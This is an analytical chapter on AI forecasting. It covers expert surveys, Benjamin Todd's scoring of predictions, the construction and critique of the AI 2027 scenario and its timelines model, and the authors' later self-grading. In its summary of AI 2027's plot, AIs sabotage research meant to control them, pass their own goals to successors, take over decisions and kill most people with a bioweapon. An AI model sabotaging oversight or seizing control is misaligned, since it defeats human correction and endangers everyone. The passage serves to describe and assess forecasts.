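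For the eighth survey, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote describes a different test, in which AI beats the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. The panel's forecasts may depend on which definition it had in mind, since wording substantially changed the medians in the AI Impacts surveys.

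The median expert gave an 80% probability that before 2100 most panellists will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

The 2050 date is easy to misquote because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%, about halfway between 2050 and 2065. The experts' unconditional median is therefore nearer 2057, though this is approximate because the medians of separate answers do not combine exactly.

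The question is also about the panel's future opinion rather than AGI itself. This settles who will judge the outcome but can confuse readers. In its first report, the institute asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid, and presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. The share and the probability are different, because someone certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" is also certain that most will not. The institute changed its wording after readers objected.

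Some of the panel's short-term forecasts can already be checked. In spring 2026, experts expected the METR time horizon at 80% success to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the progress that both groups had expected over eight months arrived within three weeks. The median superforecaster expects the time horizon to reach eight hours in 2028, and the median expert expects this in 2030, so superforecasters are no longer the more cautious group.

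### Who has been closest since 2025

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, compared several groups' forecasts with what had happened over the previous 18 months. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts less. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. By Todd's rule of thumb, what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

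Superforecasters, for example, expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize by the end of 2027.

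Todd gives two explanations for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new, faster one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread low scores. On a steady exponential trend, doubling from 10% to 20% takes the same time as doubling from 2% to 4%, so a forecaster who expects a rise from 10% to only 12% in that time will guess much too low.

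By contrast, only one of the five predictions settled by August 2026 in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* had come true. The AI Forecast Ledger keeps this public record of prominent predictions about AI. The four failures included Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. The one success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025.

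The two results are compatible. A prediction that misses its date counts as wrong in the ledger, while Todd's rule of thumb treats a company leader who was a year early as only slightly wrong. The ledger also consists of the most publicised claims, which are likely to be the boldest. Todd chose his own examples, several of them benchmarks on which AI had done unusually well, and his rule for company leaders is based on informal statements rather than a full list scored by fixed rules. Five predictions are too few to rank anyone. Todd's broader finding that forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress has better support, because the Persuasion Tournament found the same thing using questions its organisers had fixed in advance.

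Some forecasters grade their own predictions. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, makes a set of predictions for the coming year and marks them right or wrong in the next edition. Publishing the misses as well as the hits is a good habit that most AI commentators lack. But the same team chooses and grades the predictions, which cover only one year at a time. The report also doesn't attach probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or tell whether a failed prediction was made confidently or as a long shot.

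Forecasting in general has improved, but errors about AI have persisted. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs by a margin that chance could easily explain. Yet *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that top human and AI forecasters had underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Some specialists doubt that these errors show a special weakness at forecasting AI. Misses with a shared cause are weaker evidence of one, but that objection loses force when forecasters err in the same direction year after year.

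### From three years to twenty

Nobody has yet scored a large set of 20-year AI forecasts that came with probabilities. Judging long-range forecasts by a record on short-range forecasts assumes that both depend on the same knowledge. That was apparently true for nuclear weapons, because specialists knew in 1997 which governments wanted a bomb and could build one, and those facts changed slowly. It was not true for borders, or at least the specialists had no useful knowledge to begin with.

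AI forecasts probably combine assumptions that a few years of data can test with others that are harder to test. Suppose the METR time horizon has to grow from three hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours, which is just over nine doublings. This would take about three years if the horizon doubles every four months, and about five and a half if it doubles every seven. A few years of data can show which rate is right, and people who have judged such rates well deserve more trust when they project them a little further. But at either rate, the horizon would reach a working year long before 2050. A panellist who expects AGI in 2050 must therefore believe that the trend will slow down, or that long coding tasks are a poor guide to the rest of human work. Forecasts of benchmark scores for 2026 do not test the second belief.

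How much the recent misses should shift a late forecast therefore depends on the reasons behind it. Someone who expected AGI in 2050 because mathematics would take AI decades should now choose a much earlier date. There is less reason to change a 2050 forecast based on companies, laws and messy physical work holding AI back, because Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by 2026, and so far they have been right. This is a good reason for surveys to publish people's reasoning along with their dates.

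Short periods also provide direct evidence about long-range forecasts, though it accumulates slowly. One forecaster might give AGI a 2% chance of arriving each year, and another 20%. The first would then give three years without AGI a probability of 0.98³, or 94%, and the second 0.8³, or 51%. That outcome would favour the cautious forecaster by less than two to one, which should hardly move anyone who had good reasons for the higher figure. Ten years without AGI would favour the cautious forecaster by nearly eight to one. If AGI arrived in the first year, the evidence would favour the bolder forecaster by ten to one.

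## AI 2027: how it was built and criticised in 2025

*AI 2027* described month by month how AGI would arrive, whereas most participants in the forecasting surveys and tournaments gave only dates. Its five authors released the story on 3 April 2025, and almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks. The team also published a mathematical forecast of when AI would automate coding, which drew the most detailed criticism.

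### The story and its two endings

AI 2027 opens in mid-2025, when companies advertise AI agents that can order a burrito or check a budget, but the agents often make mistakes. A fictional company, OpenBrain, builds the world's largest data centres and trains a model with 200 times the computation used for GPT-4. By early 2026, OpenBrain's AI software is improving 50% faster than it would with human researchers alone.

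In the scenario, China steals OpenBrain's best model in early 2027, when the company has nearly automated coding, and the race between the US and China tightens. OpenBrain's AIs then set off the kind of intelligence explosion I. J. Good imagined and reach superintelligence within about a year. Staff notice signs that the AIs are sabotaging research meant to keep them under control. One person quits and leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

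In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on. The AIs pass their own goals on to their successors, gradually take over decisions in business and government, and build robots that build more robots. In 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company takes a few months to switch to a safer design, which works.

Lifland told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, that the team had tried to write a happy ending in which making AI safe took longer than two or three months. They could not find international politics that made it believable. They also worried that a single ending would make them look more certain of disaster than they were.

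AI 2027's stated goal was predictive accuracy, and its authors planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best rival scenarios. They argued that concrete predictions, and public disagreement with them, would let people judge years later who had been right. But they also called their task impossible, and compared it to predicting how a third world war would go in 2027.

### Wargames, reviewers and an earlier success

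The authors wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped that draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out the decisions of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. Five research supplements covered computing power, timelines, the speed of progress after AI automates coding, the AIs' goals, and security. Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

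The *AI 2027* team also cited as a past success *What 2026 Looks Like*, a shorter year-by-year story that Kokotajlo published in August 2021. They acknowledged that it got many things wrong, but credited it with four correct predictions, all made more than a year before ChatGPT: AI models would reason in writing before answering, developers would spend more computation on each answer, governments would sharply restrict exports of AI chips, and a single training run would cost $100 million.

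Two critics, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, call Kokotajlo's predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They add that his predictions about its effects on society were mostly wrong, even in direction, and that he conceded this in a discussion with one of them.

This is closer to the tested record that Helmer and Rescher wanted than most AI forecasters can offer. But it rests on one essay, and the *AI 2027* team chose which successes to mention. It is a reason to take Kokotajlo's forecasts of AI capabilities over the next few years seriously, but it offers much less support for the later chapters of *AI 2027*, which depend on how presidents, companies and the public react.

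### How METR measures a time horizon

The timelines supplement starts from METR's time horizons. METR usually works out how long each software task takes by timing skilled people, and sometimes estimates it. AIs complete nearly all the tasks that take a person less than a minute, and fail more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a smooth curve to the results and reads off the task length at which the success rate falls to 50% or 80%. If *h* is the length at which an AI succeeds half the time, a simplified version of the curve for a task of length *t* is

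success rate = 1 / (1 + *t*/*h*).

When *h* is one hour, the AI succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed at roughly this level in early 2025.

Filan, who worked at METR when he recorded the interview, mentioned that the times come from people who succeeded, so a task that hardly anyone can do still counts as short if the few who manage it are quick. The tasks also come with clear instructions and a way to check the answer, which real research often lacks. An AI could therefore have a time horizon of a month and still be unable to replace an engineer for a month.

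### From 15 minutes to a superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a leading company would have a superhuman coder. By its definition, a company has one when it can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

Their simpler method extends METR's trend until the time horizon is long enough for such a system. It needs a starting point, a finishing point, and a speed and shape for the trend. Each range in brackets is an 80% interval, meaning the forecaster thinks it has an 80% chance of containing the true value.

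| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in March 2025, at 80% success | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time horizon needed | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Time for the first doubling | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance that each doubling takes the same time | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each takes 10% less than the last | 45% | 40% |
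| Chance that each takes 10% more than the last | 10% | 10% |

The 4.5 months was a compromise between METR's long-run figure of seven months and a figure of 3.5 months since 2024, which came from only a few models. Lifland and Jurkovic then added about four months for AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models than they release. They also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up its own development. They ran the calculation many times with values drawn from ranges around these estimates. Both forecasters' median date was 2027, but Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2025 to 2039.

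AI 2027 favoured a second method, called "benchmarks and gaps". It first estimates when AI will match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks designed by METR. It then adds months for the things that make real work harder, such as huge codebases and vague instructions. Lifland's median using this method was 2028, and Jurkovic's was 2027. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch used the same method with their own estimates and got 2032.

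### Why the curve reaches infinity in 45 months

The first method's accelerating branch has a strange property. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, *n* doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

The total never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* becomes. The table compares this branch with steady doubling, before any later adjustments and assuming a 2,000-hour working year.

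| From | To | Doublings | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 46 | 206 months | 45 months |
| Any length | Infinity | Unlimited | Never | 45 months |

On the accelerating branch, reducing the length of task that AI could manage in March 2025 from 15 minutes to 15 billionths of a second delays the superhuman coder by little more than a year. When one reader ran the full simulation with the lower value, the median date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still 2026. The choice between Lifland's ten years and Jurkovic's six weeks also shifts the date on this branch by only eight months.

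The time to reach infinity is the first doubling time divided by the percentage by which each successive doubling time shrinks. If doubling times shrank by 5% instead of 10%, infinity would come after 90 months. Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for uncertainty about the first doubling time, but in April 2025 they fixed the shrinkage at 10%. Lifland told Filan that 10% had simply seemed "roughly reasonable".

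He did have arguments for some acceleration. An AI that is better than people at everything should succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. He also thought that as tasks get longer, extending them further requires fewer new skills. Going from one-minute to five-minute tasks may require many separate skills, whereas an AI that can already run a 100-year project can plan and correct its own mistakes, and needs little more to run a 500-year one.

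These arguments make it plausible that the trend will eventually speed up, but not that it had begun to do so in 2025 or would do so by 10% with each doubling. Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past equally well with a curve that reaches infinity in 2045. Lifland replied that this problem was unavoidable until forecasters found a trend that more people could agree on how to extend.

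### The evidence behind the model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes online as titotal published a critique of the supplement. He worked out the equation behind the accelerating branch, which the supplement had described only in words, and showed that it always reaches infinity. He also asked what could cause such rapid progress near the end. With the middle values, the time horizon grows from 1,000 years of work to 10,000 in about five weeks, which is too short for much new data or computing power to arrive.

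To show that very different forecasts could fit the same data, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points on the length of tasks AI can complete. Both matched closely, but by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other was at a few months. The standard run of *The Limits to Growth* had the same weakness.

In the supplement, Lifland and Jurkovic took the fact that companies now release models sooner after training them as one sign that the true trend was accelerating. But shrinking delays make progress look faster than it is. Suppose a company finishes two models a year apart, but releases the first after seven months and the second after one. The releases are only six months apart, so progress looks twice as fast as it was. Lifland and Jurkovic agreed to drop the argument.

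Titotal also found that the model fitted the past badly. The forecasters had started from the present and never checked their curves against earlier data. When he ran the calculation backwards, it implied that AI was progressing about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had sped up progress in algorithms by only 3–30%.

The authors replied that they had not examined this part of the critique closely, but that the effect of AI on research seemed reasonable to them. In December 2025 they reported a mistake in that part of the code. Suppose AI now makes research 1.1 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. If *x* is the fraction of the way from now to the superhuman coder, the team had meant to use

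speed = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5/0.1)ˣ,

but the code used

speed = 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)ˣ.

Halfway there, the intended formula gives 1.87 and the mistaken one 3.06. The team estimated that the error had brought the model's median forward by about nine months. For dates in the past, where *x* is negative, the intended formula never falls below 1, while the mistaken one falls towards zero, as if researchers without AI tools had made no progress. Titotal's backward test had therefore found a symptom of the mistake six months earlier. This is a strong reason to test such models on past data before publishing them, even when most of the inputs are guesses.

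Not every objection succeeded. When titotal fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores without fixing its ceiling, the result suggested that AIs were already close to the highest possible score. The authors replied that this made no sense because existing solutions to the tasks scored about twice as high. They were right, but their reply also shows that they set the ceiling by judgment, because they could not derive it from the data.

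Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility, even for someone who rejected the model's accelerating branch. They also called their model the least bad one available and challenged critics to build a better one. Titotal declined and recommended plans that would work however AI develops. This is sensible where such plans exist, but a government choosing between a cheap precaution now and an expensive one later still needs some idea of the odds. Kokotajlo and Lifland had shown only that a forecast was needed, because even the best available model can add little to the intuitions of the people who built it.

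### How the model looked to readers

Titotal also complained that a graph in AI 2027 misled readers. It showed a steeply rising curve running through METR's data, but the simulation had not produced that curve. The caption said that each doubling was 15% easier than the last, while the model used 10%. The latest data point was at 30 minutes instead of 15, and the two oldest models were missing. Alexander and Kokotajlo nevertheless shared versions of the graph online, and presented a new AI's result as weak evidence for the forecast. After plotting real runs of the simulation that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, Lifland agreed that the graph did not represent them, and apologised.

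The second method had a similar problem. The supplement showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores that put the key date in 2026, but the simulation used the forecasters' own estimates. Lifland's interval for that date ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Titotal first said the authors had left this out, then apologised when he found the estimates in a table, though he still thought most readers would assume the model used the fitted curve. The label "exponential" was also misleading, because the simulation made even the steady branch speed up as AI began to help with research. The authors agreed to explain both points better.

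The review process gave the model limited support. Lifland said it had received perhaps 5% of the effort that went into the scenario, and that almost none of the scenario's reviewers had looked at it. The FutureSearch forecasters had mainly supplied their own values for its inputs. Nobody had raised titotal's main objections before publication.

Some defenders thought critics had misunderstood what the supplements were for. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that nobody had derived the story from a formal model. He compared the timelines supplement to a rough calculation a writer does to check that an idea is not absurd. Another participant answered that most people outside AI research were extremely surprised to learn this.

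Kokotajlo's account was more mixed. The compute forecast went directly into the story, and early work on the AIs' goals determined which goals they had in it. The year 2027 came from his own median in early 2024, which he based on general arguments and a crude early version of the second method. Later modelling moved his median to 2028. The team considered shifting the story by a year, but decided that this would take a lot of work and would not change its implications. They disclosed the difference in a footnote but kept 2027 in the title.

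Lifland admitted that the supplement did not prominently disclose how much it relied on intuition. He thought the forecast was informative and hesitated to add a warning because readers outside his community might then dismiss it as useless. His worry was reasonable, but leaving out the warning gave readers too much confidence in the model. In December 2025 the team added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

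Critics also faced complaints about presentation. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked titotal for the substance of the critique but objected to the word "bad" in its title. With that word, titotal judged the model before presenting any argument, though the arguments that followed were specific enough to check.

### Citations, "mathiness" and a very small number

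Another critic said that AI 2027 misused citations. In the scenario, AIs improve rapidly in early 2027 through a technique in which a model spends extra effort on a problem and then learns to reach the same answer with less effort. AI 2027 says that such self-improvement had already had "minor successes" in general intelligence, and links to a 2018 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues. That paper tested the idea on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest route through a small network. It did not show that the method could handle complex real-world tasks, which it left to future work.

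The critic was right that the paper gives no evidence about general intelligence. It does show that researchers had proposed the technique and made it work on simple problems, which is all that anyone writing in 2025 could cite for a story set in 2027. But the step from mathematics to tasks without clear answers is one of the largest in the plot, and it needed an argument rather than just a link. The critic also said that the authors did this repeatedly, but one example is not enough to show that.

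The newsletter article *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast #54* made a broader charge of "mathiness". The economist Paul Romer popularised this term in 2015 for work that looks mathematically rigorous but only loosely connects its equations to its verbal claims. The charge fits the published graph and the unused RE-Bench curve very well, but it fits the model as a whole less well because the authors published their code, and an outsider could find its faults in his spare time. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another reader recalled experimenting with the code and setting the chance of the accelerating curve to about zero because it looked suspicious.

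The same article says that the team failed to quantify its uncertainty, although the supplement gave intervals running past 2050. It also repeats a calculation by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who gave each of eight conditions for the scenario a 5% chance and multiplied them:

0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004, or about 4 in 100 billion.

Here too, each figure has to be conditional on the earlier ones. Several of the conditions would probably come true together if AI progressed quickly, so the later figures should be much higher. If each condition had a 50% chance, the chance of all eight would be 0.4%, and at 80% each it would be 17%. The result depends almost entirely on Marcus's choice of 5%, which is as intuitive as the 10% in the *AI 2027* model.

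### "AI as Normal Technology"

Twelve days after *AI 2027* appeared, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) published a rival view of the future in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades, and called the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They expected people to remain in control of AI and controlling it to become a growing part of their jobs.

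They based this on how long inventions take to have effects. In a talk with the same title, Narayanan described four stages, using language models as the example. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into a product such as a code editor, some people start using the product, and organisations finally change how they work. Each stage has its own delays, and a more capable model removes only some of them. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although better systems exist and the cost of not adopting them is enormous.

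This argument is strong for hospitals, courts and airports, but weaker against the central step in *AI 2027*, where a company uses its own AI to write its own code without needing anyone else's permission. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI cannot become generally capable inside a laboratory, because it needs real-world experience, which takes time to collect. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether AI research can speed up greatly before the rest of the economy changes.

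Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with the *AI 2027* team about whether anyone should write scenarios at all. When the team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would be much like 2025. When pressed about 2035 or 2045, they declined to give a scenario because they think such forecasting makes sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. They say the future depends heavily on political choices, much as Grübler and Nakicenovic had said of carbon emissions.

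Their essay nevertheless claims to describe "the median outcome", a claim about probability, though they did not try to quantify any probabilities. This makes it harder to score than *AI 2027*, and its caution should not count as accuracy. They did make some testable predictions, including that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections.

Journalists and other writers soon treated the two works as the main alternatives. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) compared them and argued that AI is much less knowable than electricity or the internet. The essay *Understanding AI as a social technology* traced the ideas in *AI 2027* to two writers of speculative fiction, including Vernor Vinge. *Scientific American* had similarly compared Drexler to Jules Verne. The link to fiction is real, but Good had made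 the argument about self-improving machines decades before Vinge's essay, and the argument's appearance in novels does not affect whether it is correct.

In July 2025 members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote together that November, explains why. By then the *AI 2027* team had moved their own dates later, and both sides expected the world of early 2029 to look much like the present. Both also thought that AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but neither would be very surprised if it still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. High benchmark scores therefore cannot show which side is right, and the two teams began working on measures that could.

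Both sides also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. This already looks doubtful, since AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor had written in their guide that no breakthrough in AI's abilities should weaken their view, because they expect its effects to be slow even if its abilities grow quickly. But in the joint essay they said it would count against their view if AI that can do virtually everything people can were developed and deployed within ten years.

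## How AI 2027 was scored and revised, 2025–2026

*AI 2027* made dated claims about 2025, so readers could start checking it within months. An early check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that everything the scenario had placed in August 2025 had more or less happened by the end of September, about one month late. If five months of predicted events take six, progress is running at about 83% of the predicted pace, and the superhuman coder due in March 2027 would arrive nearly five months late.

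### The pace-of-progress multiplier

Two of the scenario's authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo, published a fuller assessment in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* scored the numerical predictions with a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that figure in October, so a rise predicted to take two months took about six, a pace of roughly a third.

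Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, they moved the period later still, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

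Stretching the scenario's calendar by one ratio assumes that the ratio holds throughout. But in the later chapters AI greatly speeds up AI research, which it had barely begun to do in 2025, so that year's pace was weak evidence about the most important part of the scenario.

AI 2027's clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AIs fix real software bugs. The best score was 72% at publication, and the scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. Participants in a forecasting survey also expected too much, predicting 88% by the end of the year when the result was 81%. AI 2027 came close on revenue, predicting $18 billion a year for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The survey's participants underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half.

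The authors judged most of the verbal predictions to be on pace, though some were easy. They acknowledged that their description of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when they published it. AI 2027 also predicted that, without a user's encouragement, deployed AIs would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023–2024. After xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the authors listed the incident as a possible counterexample. They could not decide whether it counted, because users had provoked some of the behaviour and the prediction had no rule for mixed cases.

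The worst score was for uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI software research. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the AI Futures Project's own estimate, uplift was at only 17% of the prediction, and that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The objection was serious because the scenario's whole plot depends on uplift. The project replied that it had written the scenario before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Its estimate of uplift for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025. The team said uplift had grown during the year, but from a lower starting point than it had assumed, and that it badly wanted better data.

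### How the averaging changes the result

Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, where progress was mostly on pace. Averaging within each category and then across categories gave an overall pace of 58–66%. Without grouping by category, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%.

For example, suppose that seven predictions about computing power are exactly on pace, and that eight others, two in each of four other categories, are at half pace. The average over predictions is (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) / 15, or 73%. The average over categories is (1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5, or 60%.

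The authors preferred categories because they were more uncertain about what AI could do with a given amount of computing power than about how much there would be. That reason is sensible, but the choice matters. The table applies different paces to the story's calendar, before any allowance for slower growth in computing power.

| Pace | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
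| 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

AI 2027's score for time horizons depends on which forecast counts as the prediction. METR's time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in the published graph, which was mistaken. The first figure is the better test of the model, but the second is fairer to readers, who had seen the graph and had no way of knowing that it did not show the model's output.

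In July 2026 the authors added a note that, with more data, the overall pace looked more like 75%. In August they raised the estimate to 70–90%, but they had also changed the list of predictions. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which would include the SWE-bench miss, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025, which had mostly done well. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the new list.

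AI 2027's largest error by then concerned AI's prominence in public opinion, because the survey its authors had chosen to measure it showed no change. AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier, so they wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure. One reader trusted the survey more than the authors' impressions, which came from people unusually interested in AI. In the discussion under *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, an author agreed that anyone with no other information should trust the survey more.

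The August review also recorded misses that no multiplier captured. In the scenario's mid-2026, China's government merges the country's AI projects and pours resources into computing power, and the leading American company has good protection against criminal hackers. The authors thought neither had happened. Their forecast that Chinese models would be about six months behind was nearly right, as one index put the gap at about four months.

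The self-assessment includes a public spreadsheet of every prediction and its result, which is a major strength because outsiders can recalculate the score. But the authors already knew the results when they decided how to weight the predictions and which ones to retire. The multiplier also does not measure calibration. A forecaster who was sure of 2027 and one who gave it a one-in-six chance could both get a pace of 65%, though the second deserves a much better score.

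### The most likely year and the median

The title confused readers from the start about what the team believed. Kokotajlo's single most likely year was 2027, but the team's medians were later. So in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one faster than about 80% of the futures the team considered possible.

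The most likely year can come well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. In August 2026, Lifland forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. He gave it a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. So 40% of his probability falls in the 31 months before the median, at about 15% a year, and another 40% falls in the four decades after it, at about 1% a year. His most likely year is therefore almost certainly before 2030.

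The most likely year can thus have only about a 15% chance. AI 2027 could reasonably set its story in that year, but putting a single year in the title suggests far more confidence.

Some readers also mistakenly believed that the authors had described the scenario as faster than their most likely case. The authors replied that it was faster than their medians, but close to what most of them considered the most likely year. Another reader objected that a scenario moves too fast if its writer keeps choosing the most likely next event. Suppose that each of ten steps has a 70% chance of taking two months and a 30% chance of taking eight. Choosing the likelier duration every time gives a total of 20 months, but the average total is 38 months, and the chance of no delay at all is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. One author replied that "most likely year" referred to their overall probability distribution, not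 to a date reached by choosing the likeliest event at each step. That answers the objection for the year in the title, but not for the timing of each event within the scenario.

### Later, then earlier

The authors moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. The table shows their median dates, except in the last row. The milestones differ slightly. A superhuman coder is somewhat more capable than an automated coder, and a superhuman AI researcher is more capable than either.

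| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

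In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a post about the changes, subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings". Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to late 2029, but the scenario's title made readers likely to overestimate the change. Anyone who took 2027 for the team's median would have thought he had moved it by nearly three years.

In April, the forecasts began to shift back to earlier dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cited new METR measurements and new models that had kept to the faster trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months each, this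 judgment alone accounts for about six months of a revision of roughly a year and a half.

By August the authors had grown unhappy with time horizons, partly because nobody knew what length would be enough. They added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Their simple version of the uplift method assumes that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. If *u* is uplift today, *U* the uplift at which coding is automated and *d* the doubling time,

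time remaining = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's estimates were *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5 months, which give 21 months, or May 2028. The full model, in which AI also speeds up AI research, gave him an earlier date.

The weak point is *u*, which Kokotajlo set at 2 as a compromise between sources. Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4 in a survey, while a METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR itself thought too low. With the other two numbers unchanged, a *u* of 4 gives September 2027 and a *u* of 1.04 gives April 2030.

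The three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But their agreement is weak evidence because one person chose the inputs for all three. The authors admitted that they might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, although they had tried not to look at the results beforehand. Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his own uplift values.

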